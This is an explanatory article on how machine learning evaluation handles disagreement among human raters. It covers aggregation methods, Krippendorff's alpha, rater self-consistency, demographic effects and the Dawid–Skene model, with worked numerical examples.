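# Modelling rater disagreement and subjective judgements in machine learning evaluation

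## Subjective ratings and how they become a single score

Much of machine learning depends on people's judgements of text. A company that wants software to hide abusive comments pays people to mark comments as abusive or acceptable, trains a model on those marks, and tests it against further marks. Chatbot developers use judgements of how helpful replies are in the same way, and researchers who study machine-written fiction use judgements of prose quality. The people who judge are called raters (many papers say annotators or labellers), and each comment, reply or passage is called an item.

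Raters often disagree about the same item, but a model or a test usually needs one value for it. The common remedies are to average the ratings or ask an expert. Newer methods predict how each person or group would judge the item and then combine the predictions, for example as a jury whose make-up the developer states openly. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works and describes a shift from treating disagreement as noise around one true answer towards treating it as something to predict.

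### Judgements with no answer key

Some rating tasks have a right answer that does not depend on the rater. Someone who marks "no dog" on a clear photograph of a dog has made a mistake. But whether a comment is offensive depends partly on who reads it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that non-Black raters are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. There is no external standard for deciding which readers are right. Raters do agree on some items, however. An eight-country study, also cited in the paper, found wide differences over sexually explicit language, but people in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful.

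Helpfulness depends on what the user wanted, which the prompt often leaves open. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of paired chatbot replies and found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two raters can prefer different replies without either misreading anything. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. They sorted the causes by hand and agreed only moderately with one another.

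With prose, even the direction of a preference can depend on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers from graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to choose, blind, between excerpts by human writers and by AI models. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers' odds of picking the AI excerpt for writing quality were 0.13 times their odds of picking the human one, while for general readers they were 1.82 times. Both groups preferred the AI text once the researchers had fine-tuned a model on each imitated author's complete works, so the split is not fixed. Readers' reasons also differed. In a related experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that lay judges mostly cited flow, organisation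 and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of characters. Adding raters of either kind would give a more precise measure of that group's taste but would not show which group's taste is correct.

### Two aims of rating

Röttger and colleagues distinguish between prescriptive and descriptive rating, which serve different purposes. In prescriptive rating, raters apply a written policy as uniformly as they can, regardless of their own views. A social media company needs labels of this kind to enforce its content rules. In descriptive rating, raters record what they think, which is what a researcher needs to study how beliefs about hate speech vary.

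The aim determines what a disagreement means. If two raters apply the same policy to the same comment and reach different labels, something has gone wrong: one of them has misapplied the rules, or the rules are unclear about such a case. The remedy is to correct the label or rewrite the rules. If the aim is to record opinions, the same difference is data, and removing it would defeat the purpose of asking. (A careless click can still look exactly like sincere dissent.)

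Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions alone change raters' labels. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and asked every group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
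| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The control group, which got an official-sounding question and a definition, disagreed as much as people asked about their feelings. Only the detailed guidelines increased agreement. The kappa of 0.78 shows that twenty people could apply the guidelines alike, but not that the guidelines define hate speech well.

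Many datasets follow neither aim clearly, which Röttger and colleagues call an undesirable middle ground. One example is *HelpSteer2*, for which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA had at least three raters score each reply, and added two more when the helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart. They then kept only the three ratings in closest agreement, dropped raters who consistently disagreed with others, and removed items that still had a gap of more than 2 points. This filtering removed about half of all ratings. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Clearer guidelines account for some of that rise, but discarding outlying ratings raises agreement whether or not they were mistaken, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences reflect individual preference. Zhang and colleagues obtained their 24% from the same collection after restoring the items with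 high disagreement.

### Four ways to reach one value

Ratings form a table with a row for each item and a column for each rater, and in practice almost all of its cells are empty. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). There were 17,280 raters, so only about three cells in every ten thousand contain a rating. When the scale was reduced to two labels, with any rating of 1 or more counted as toxic, raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

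The table below uses invented data on the same scale, with no missing values. Its last four columns show the results of four common methods.

| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Rater E | Mean | Median | Majority vote | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

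All four methods put comment 1 near the top of the scale. For comment 3 they give four different values.

The mean uses the size of every rating, so a single strong objection can move it. Without Rater E's rating, comment 2 would have a mean of 0.25 rather than 1.0. The mean also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, so comment 2's median would still be 0 if Rater E had given it a 1 instead of a 4.

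Majority vote takes the most frequent rating and counts every rater equally, whereas some methods weight raters by estimated reliability. Comment 3 receives a 0 with only two votes out of five, because the three people who found it toxic each chose a different number. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes a stricter version that requires more than half the votes. Under that rule, comment 3 has no label, and the team must discard it or find another rater.

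In expert adjudication, a skilled person, often a specialist in the domain, inspects the item and decides its label. Suppose comment 2 contains a coded insult that only Rater E and the expert recognised. Xu and Jurgens warn about this kind of case, where true experts may be outnumbered in a vote.

The choice matters even more when the result must be a yes or no. With a cut-off of 1, comment 2 is toxic by its mean and harmless by its median. The order of steps can also change the label. Comment 3 is harmless if the developer takes the majority vote on the five-point scale and then applies the cut-off, but toxic, by three votes to two, if the developer first converts each rating to toxic or not toxic.

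No average is best in every case. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025), which combines predictions from several models, recommends the median for ordered scales because it is less sensitive to outliers and majority vote doesn't use the order. But in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), where people rated the truthfulness of public statements, the mean came closest to the verdicts of expert fact-checkers, the median did worse, and majority vote tended to overrate false statements. A measure other than closeness to experts might reverse that ranking. Categories with no order, such as "threat", "insult" and "spam", have no meaningful mean or median, so majority vote is the usual fallback.

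One weakness of adjudication is that it makes one person's view final. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text from chatbots, first-pass raters mostly chose "no error", while the medical experts and fact-checkers who adjudicated mostly chose "error". The first-pass raters saw every section and the groups' figures come from different subsets, so part of the gap may come from which sections reached the adjudicators. Most sections had only one adjudicator, and a second might have disagreed. Gordon and colleagues cite a misinformation task in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages.

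A gold label is a single value that developers treat as the correct answer, whichever method produced it. A soft label instead records the share of raters who chose each option. For comment 3, the soft label is 40% for 0 and 20% each for 2, 3 and 4. Soft labels preserve splits that averages erase. For example, five ratings of 2 have the same mean and median as the ratings 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, but a different soft label. However, soft labels don't record which raters disagreed. Rater E gave all three comments a 4, but the soft labels would be the same if those ratings had come from three different raters.

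Majority voting discards minority ratings, which is a serious loss if the same people are repeatedly outvoted. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual raters with the majority label on the items each had rated. The majority matched most raters about equally well for joy, but for disgust, agreement was very low (kappa under 0.3) for 27 of 82 raters. Some of the 27 may have been careless or confused, but that probably doesn't explain low agreement in a third of the pool. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, argues that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. But a vote favours whichever view is most common among the raters hired, so the direction of the bias depends on recruitment.

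### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement, the percentage of matching ratings, is misleading when one label is common, because raters who both use it often will match often by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Its definition is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance alone had assigned the ratings. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

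*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, each label the same ten items 0 or 1. The table below shows how many items received each pair of labels.

| | Owen chose 0 | Owen chose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg chose 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg chose 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

Meg and Owen differ on four of the ten items (3 + 1), so Dₒ is 4/10, or 0.4. Dₑ is the probability that two ratings drawn without replacement from the pool of all twenty differ. The pool holds fourteen 0s and six 1s, so Dₑ is 2 × (14/20) × (6/19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, which means the raters' agreement is barely better than chance even though they match on 60% of the items.

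When ratings are on a scale, alpha can weight each disagreement by its size. With squared distances, a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the points were treated as ordered and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated labels, because most disagreements were only one point apart. The data included only 159 of the 200 possible ratings, but alpha, unlike many older measures, can be calculated with missing ratings.

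Social scientists commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. This threshold suits prescriptive rating, where a low value means the policy or the training needs work. Röttger and colleagues point out that in descriptive rating, agreement statistics can at best indicate how subjective the task is. A low alpha in that case may accurately reflect a divided public.

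### Pseudo-human judgement

The medians in the invented table are 4, 0 and 2. No rater gave that set of scores or the majority set of 4, 0 and 0. A model trained on either set learns to predict the scores of a person who does not exist. Gordon and colleagues call this composite an "aggregated pseudo-human", meaning the majority voice in the ratings. Gordon (2023), in *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, objects that it ignores the labels of minority groups.

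The word "pseudo-human" can also describe the output of a rater model, which predicts how a particular person would judge a new item, or of a simulated rater, which is a language model prompted to judge as a given person or group would. In this wider sense, a pseudo-human judgement is one that no single person gave, whether it comes from averaging people's judgements or from modelling them. A modelled rating can keep a minority's view separate where an average could hide it. But an average is based on what people said about the item, whereas the person a modelled rating represents may never have seen the item and might reject the rating. An adjudicated label is not pseudo-human in either sense, because an identifiable expert gave it and can be asked to defend it.

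*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) asks dataset builders "whose truth is the ground truth". For comment 2, the answer might be the four raters who saw little or nothing wrong, Rater E, the expert, the people the insult is aimed at, or some stated mixture of them. Gordon and colleagues hold that developers are responsible for making this choice explicitly. Calculating alpha or adding more raters does not settle it. A model that scores comment 2 at 0 is neither right nor wrong until someone has decided whose judgement the evaluation should reproduce.

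## Telling rater error from real difference of opinion

Rater E gave all three comments in the invented table a 4. This rater may have caught the coded insult in comment 2, may find most online comments toxic, or may have clicked the same button three times to finish sooner. A developer would want to keep the ratings in the first two cases and discard them in the third.

### Sources of disagreement

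Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the item, the task and the rater. Raters disagree about an item when its wording is ambiguous or context is missing. They also disagree when the task has vague guidelines, an awkward interface or a fine-grained scale, since such a scale leaves more room to differ than a yes-or-no question. Raters bring their own values and experience, and they also get tired, rush and misread. These sources overlap, since whether a sentence is ambiguous can depend on the question raters are asked about it.

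Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic variation, which follows a pattern that a model could learn, such as a rater objecting to every swear word, from random variation, such as misclicks. Systematic variation can include errors as well as opinions. If a rater misreads the same slang term every time, a model trained on that person's ratings will learn the error.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) turns these sources into a statistical model in which the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t depends on five quantities.

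| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | The reading of the item that raters share | Nearly everyone sees a death threat as toxic |
| δᵢⱼ | The rater's own stable reading of that item | One rater finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive |
| βⱼ | How hard the item is for everyone | "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic |
| ρᵢ | The rater's tendency across all items | One rater is strict, or often misses sarcasm |
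| σᵢⱼₜ | Passing influences on that occasion | Fatigue or distraction |

They fitted versions of the model to labels for 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters had decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained every label. Two months later the same raters judged whether each explained label made sense, without knowing who had given it.

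Whether error rates varied more between items or between raters depended on how Chew and colleagues defined error. When they counted every departure from the consensus label, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between raters (0.30). When they counted only cases where raters later rejected their own labels, error rates varied far more between raters (1.19) than between items (0.05). The figures for raters are rough because there were only four raters.

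These raters may also have disagreed less than their labels suggest. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which uses the same data, reports kappas of only 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs of raters. Yet Chew and colleagues estimate a probability of about 0.90 that a rater would accept a typical explained label. The explanations may have persuaded some raters, but it seems likely that raters often chose different labels when they would have accepted either. A question that allows only one answer hides this kind of agreement.

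### How often raters contradict themselves

Asking the same person about the same item again can reveal slips. Researchers rarely do this. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

They then ran their own test on four tasks. For each task, they took 50 items that the original raters of an existing dataset had disagreed on. They recruited US crowdworkers whose first language was English and whose previous work had a 100% approval rate, and asked them to label the items twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 people who began, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

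| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters therefore changed their answer about a quarter of the time. Even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so the changes did not come only from a few careless people. In an earlier study of hate speech, which used the same recruitment platform and a similar gap between labelling rounds, raters repeated 74.5% of their labels.

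If all raters held the same opinions and differed only through random slips, two raters would agree with each other as often as one rater agrees with their own labels when labelling the same items again. The gap between the two disagreement rates is therefore a rough measure of stable differences between people. On offensive language, two raters gave different labels 31.7% of the time and a single rater did so 25.6% of the time, a gap of only about 6 percentage points. The gap was 14 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, although researchers usually regard that task as more objective. These figures come from 16 people labelling items chosen because they were contested, so they probably overstate how often raters change their labels on ordinary items.

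Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues cite found that raters became less consistent as the time between their two answers grew. People who see an item twice in one session may remember their first answer, while over a long interval some may change their minds.

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed diagnosing individual items by measuring how well raters agree with each other and with themselves. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they disagree with both themselves and each other, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters did poor work. To test this, two researchers classified the items by hand as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement scores. But the two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from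 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so the test is weak evidence either way.

### The disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses repeated ratings to correct classifier scores. The corrected scores are meant to compare a classifier with each rater's primary label, the label that person would give most often if they judged the item many times without remembering their earlier answers. The paper's main example is the Jigsaw dataset, which has 1.8 million online comments with 4 to 10 ratings each. In 100,696 cases, a rater judged the same comment more than once.

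1. **Measure self-contradiction.** Few comments have enough repeated ratings to study alone, so Gordon and colleagues pool comments on which raters were about equally split. Where about 60% of raters had said "toxic", raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time.

2. **Convert this to a flip rate.** Let p be the probability that a rating differs from the rater's primary label. With two possible labels, a rater's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate of self-contradiction is r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2. For r = 0.291, p is about 0.18.

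3. **Correct the split.** Some observed "toxic" ratings are flips by people who usually say "not toxic", and the reverse. If s is the observed share of "toxic" ratings, the estimated share of "toxic" primary labels is (s − p) / (1 − 2p). A split of 60% to 40% becomes about 65% to 35%.

4. **Score the classifier against individuals.** Gordon and colleagues draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and compare the classifier's answer with every one. If it calls this comment toxic, it is right for about 65% of people and wrong for 35%.

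They report the results with several measures, including ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The best published model for the Jigsaw data had a ROC AUC of 0.95 on the usual test, which uses one aggregated label per comment. Gordon and colleagues considered a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's label. It would score 1 on the usual test but only 0.73 against individual raters' primary labels. The 0.95 and 0.73 therefore come from different classifiers, but the score of a real one, an LSTM (a type of neural network common before today's language models), fell by a similar amount, from 0.973 to 0.726.

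These results date from 2021 and the classifiers are now old, but a stronger model would not remove the problem, because the imaginary classifier's score depends only on the ratings. The score reflects how many people will disagree with even the best yes-or-no decisions. A model that gives graded scores could beat 0.73 on this measure by ranking comments according to how many people object to them. The imaginary classifier did much better on less subjective tasks, reaching 99.7% accuracy at identifying the meaning of a word and 91.1% at recognising objects in images. It reached 62.6% at rating the credibility of articles.

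The 0.73 is sensitive to the estimated flip rate, and would be 0.70 with no correction for flips. Gordon and colleagues also offer a method for datasets without repeated ratings, which predicts each rater's labels from those of raters with similar habits and counts wrong predictions as flips. On the Jigsaw data, this method gives 0.81. On a dataset of adult web pages, it estimated a flip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeated ratings. The method can count a sincere but unusual opinion as noise because no similar rater shares it.

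To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues took 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction closed 35.5% of the gap between the original ROC AUC and the one calculated from those primary labels.

The correction can also reduce a minority's estimated share to zero, as a majority vote does. This happens when the flip rate is higher than the minority's share of the ratings. The method corrects the overall split without identifying which ratings were flips, so it cannot show whether Rater E meant the 4.

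### How much group membership explains

If disagreement reflects real differences between people, some of it might vary with age, gender or race. Most datasets have too few ratings per item to check. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to fix this, using a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

One part of Aroyo and colleagues' dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by all 123 members of a US pool that the researchers recruited to balance age groups and racial or ethnic groups. Safety experts also labelled these 350 conversations. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe.

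Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Rater E might have failed that second check. The remaining 104 raters answered "safe" about 60% of the time, "unsafe" 33% and "unsure" 6%. Raters in the same group did not always agree, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters scored highest on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters most often gave their group's most popular answer.

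Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of DICES with models that allow demographic effects to combine. They found that race and gender interacted, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women, so modelling each characteristic separately would miss part of the pattern. Indigenous raters were particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but there were only ten of them. The screening may also have affected the results, because one reason for suspecting a rater was unusually frequent disagreement with others, and a sincere dissenter might disagree just as often. The researchers reduced this risk by inspecting each suspect's ratings by hand before removing anyone.

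Later studies suggest that demographic groups explain a fairly small part of the variation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed labels of sexism in tweets and attributed 92% of the variance to differences between tweets. Demographics and unexplained error accounted for the other 8%. The 92% figure depends on which tweets are included, since mixing obviously sexist posts with obviously harmless ones increases the differences between tweets. Some groups still differed sharply. The odds that a rater from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group.

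*Who and What?* (2026) compared two models of offensive-language ratings, based on the same texts, the same guidelines and raters with similar characteristics. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. The paper attributes much of the variation to how individuals react to particular items, which neither the item nor the rater's characteristics can explain alone. How well demographics explain ratings also depends on the topic. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which demographics did not consistently explain ratings of sentiment or word similarity, where a rater's social position matters less than it does for racist language.

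### The ecological fallacy

Even a large difference between groups is weak evidence of any one member's view. Inferring a person's view from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

In a conversation described by Homan and colleagues, a user told a chatbot that they were going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans may explain the gap.

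Suppose a developer used these figures to predict "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater. The predictions would be wrong for 16 of the 48 raters (7 Black and 9 White), compared with 23 if the developer predicted "unsafe" for everyone. Using race therefore reduces the errors, but a third of the predictions are still wrong, even though Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a substantial difference.

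The same figures are also evidence that a pool with few Black raters would underestimate how many people object to this conversation. They don't justify treating one Black rater as speaking for the rest, or replacing a White rater's answer with the White average.

### Predicting which items will divide raters

Developers could save money by collecting more ratings only for contentious items, if they could spot those items in advance. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tested whether models could do this from the text alone. They trained models on half of the items in three datasets, used a quarter to tune them and tested them on the rest. Some models predicted the variance of an item's ratings directly, while others predicted how many raters would choose each point on the scale. The table shows the range of results across models.

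| Dataset | Average ratings per item | Rank correlation with actual variance | F1 for detecting any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, 3-point scale | 4 | 0.34–0.39 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Hate speech, 3-point scale | 11 | 0.42–0.45 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Toxicity, 5-point scale | 5 | 0.29–0.31 | 0.92 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a model had ordered the items perfectly from least to most divisive. The correlations are moderate at best. Part of the shortfall is probably noise in the target, because the variance of four or five ratings depends heavily on who happened to be asked. That may be one reason the hate speech data, with about 11 ratings per item, gave the best results. The models also used a small text encoder, so a larger encoder might do better.

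F1 combines the share of flagged items that raters disagreed on with the share of all disagreed-on items that the model flagged. The model scored 0.92 for toxicity, but raters disagreed to some extent on about 85% of those comments, so a program that flagged every comment would also score about 0.92.

Zhang and Çöltekin also tried to predict polarisation, meaning that raters gather at opposite ends of the scale. They define an opposition index as

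2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

where the three quantities are the shares of low, middle and high ratings. It runs from 0, when no ratings fall at one of the two ends, to 1, when raters split evenly between the ends. On the five-point scale, 0 and 1 count as low and 3 and 4 as high. Comment 3 in the invented table, with ratings of 0, 2, 0, 3 and 4, has an index of 2 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.64. Comment 2 has an index of 0.4, entirely because of Rater E.

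The models could distinguish items with no opposition from items with moderate opposition, but they underestimated the most polarised ones. When the true polarisation index was close to 1, they typically predicted about 0.4. Such items were rare in the training data, and one or two careless ratings can make an item look polarised. Zhang and Çöltekin add that some polarisation may come from raters' ideology or experience, which no model could infer from the text. For now, these predictions could help researchers decide where to collect extra ratings, but they would miss many of the items that divide people most.

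### What one rating per item leaves open

In most datasets, each rater judges an item only once. Each rating therefore combines the rater's own reading of the item (δᵢⱼ in the notation of Chew and colleagues) with momentary influences (σᵢⱼₜ), and the two cannot be separated.

An even split in a single round of ratings is hard to interpret because it can arise in two ways. Half of the raters may firmly believe that a comment is toxic and the other half that it is not, or every rater may be undecided and answer as if tossing a coin. A developer could distinguish the two cases by asking the same raters again, since firm raters would repeat their answers and undecided ones would change theirs half the time.

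A rater's general strictness (ρᵢ) is easier to estimate if raters judge many of the same items. Otherwise, a rater who looks strict may just have received worse comments. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a similar problem. One rater named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Agreement changed when the researchers restricted the analysis to a subset based on rater behaviour, but they could not tell how much of the change came from the rater rather than the choice of items.

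DICES avoids this problem in its 350-conversation part, where every rater judged every conversation. But each rater judged each conversation only once, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from rater error or poor task design.

Repeated ratings would help catch slips, but not a mistake that a rater makes every time. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater who considers sarcasm offensive but keeps missing it in "Whatever you say, boss". That rater would label the comment inoffensive both times and appear to hold a stable opinion. To discover the mistake, a developer would have to ask the rater to explain the label.

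## Estimating one answer by weighting raters

Comparing raters with one another can reveal some of the unreliable ones, even when each rater has judged an item only once. One family of methods does this by assuming that every item has a single correct label, which nobody can observe directly. These methods estimate the correct labels and each rater's error rates together, so they give more weight to accurate raters. They treat any label that differs from the correct one as a mistake.

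### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known of these methods began in medicine, where doctors taking the same patient's history can record different answers and may never learn who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the true answers.

In their model, each item i has a hidden true label. The prevalence of label k, written πₖ, is the share of items whose true label is k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might give. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that rater j gives label l when the true label is k.

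*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two possible labels. Label 1 is correct for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. Three raters judge an item, and the table shows how likely each rater was to answer as they did.

| Rater | Answer given | Probability if label 1 is true | Probability if label 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
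| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the entries in each column together and then by the label's prevalence gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for label 2. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 11% and 89%. Label 2 is more probable even though two of the three raters chose label 1, because label 1 is rare and both of those raters often choose it when the correct label is 2.

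In practice, nobody knows the prevalences or the confusion matrices in advance. Dawid and Skene look for the values that make the observed ratings most probable. If yᵢⱼ is the label that rater j gave item i, the quantity to maximise is the likelihood

∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The part after ∏ᵢ does the calculation from the example for each possible true label and adds up the results, and ∏ᵢ multiplies these sums across all items. Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model also assumes an item affects a rater's answer only through its true label, so no toxic comment is harder to recognise than another.

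A developer could count each rater's errors if the true labels were known, and could use the calculation above to get the labels if the error rates were known. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates, using the latest estimate of one to update the other.

1. Start with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate the prevalences and each rater's confusion matrix, treating the current labels as correct.
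3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising. From the second round, an item that is 90% likely to be toxic counts as nine-tenths of a toxic item and one-tenth of a harmless one.

Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" way to get the estimates. But *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) notes that EM finds a local optimum, a solution that no small change would improve. A different starting guess may lead to a different answer.

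### One round by hand

In this invented example, five raters judge ten comments. Raters P, Q and R share one view of what counts as toxic, and S and T share another.

| Comments | P, Q and R | S and T | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| 4–6 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 7–10 | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a simpler "one-coin" version of the model, in which each rater's probability of being right doesn't depend on the true label. This version keeps the arithmetic short. Before any ratings, the two labels are equally likely.

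**Estimating the raters.** P, Q and R match the majority vote 10 times out of 10, and S and T match it 6 times out of 10. An accuracy of 100% would mean that a rater could never make a mistake, so programs often add a small count to every cell. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer per rater gives accuracies of 11/12 for P, Q and R, and 7/12 for S and T.

**Estimating the contested labels.** If comment 7 is not toxic, three raters were right and two were wrong, which has a probability of (11/12)³ × (5/12)², or about 0.134. If it is toxic, the probability is (1/12)³ × (7/12)², or about 0.0002. The first probability is 679 times the second, so the estimated probability of "not toxic" is 99.9%. The same is true of comments 8, 9 and 10.

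Although the raters split three to two, the model gives one answer a probability close to 1. If it had given all five raters their average accuracy of 78%, the probability would have been only 78%. With unequal accuracies, it would take eight raters like S to outweigh one like P.

Further rounds barely change these figures, because the new labels match the ones used to score the raters. EM discounts the minority more gradually if it starts from the share of votes for each label instead of the winning label. In that case, without the imaginary answers, the majority's estimated accuracy rises from 84% to 97% to almost 100%, while the minority's falls from 76% to 63% to 60%.

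If EM starts from S and T's labels instead, it gives each of the four contested comments a probability of about 97% of being "toxic" and estimates that P, Q and R are unreliable. The ratings are compatible with either interpretation. The majority's has the higher likelihood because it requires 8 mistakes in total rather than 12, but only because more raters share that view.

Full confusion matrices would describe S and T differently but would still treat their disagreement as error. The two raters would appear to recognise every toxic comment but wrongly object to four of the seven harmless ones.

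### Careless workers and factual questions

Assuming one true label works well when raters differ mainly in care or skill. A person who clicks "toxic" every time is equally likely to give that answer whatever the truth, so their rating multiplies the probabilities of "toxic" and "not toxic" by the same amount and doesn't affect the estimate. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a biased rater can still be informative. If someone calls almost everything toxic, their rare "not toxic" is strong evidence that the item isn't toxic.

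*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used data from an online language game in which some players had confessed to spamming. One of them almost always gave the most common answer, which can produce respectable accuracy without effort. Under the Dawid–Skene model, this player's confusion matrix had nearly identical rows, so the player's answers had little influence. On the game's data, the model matched 94% of the gold labels, compared with 88% for majority vote. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 92% and 90%. On a word-meaning task, where nearly every rater was accurate, both methods reached 99%.

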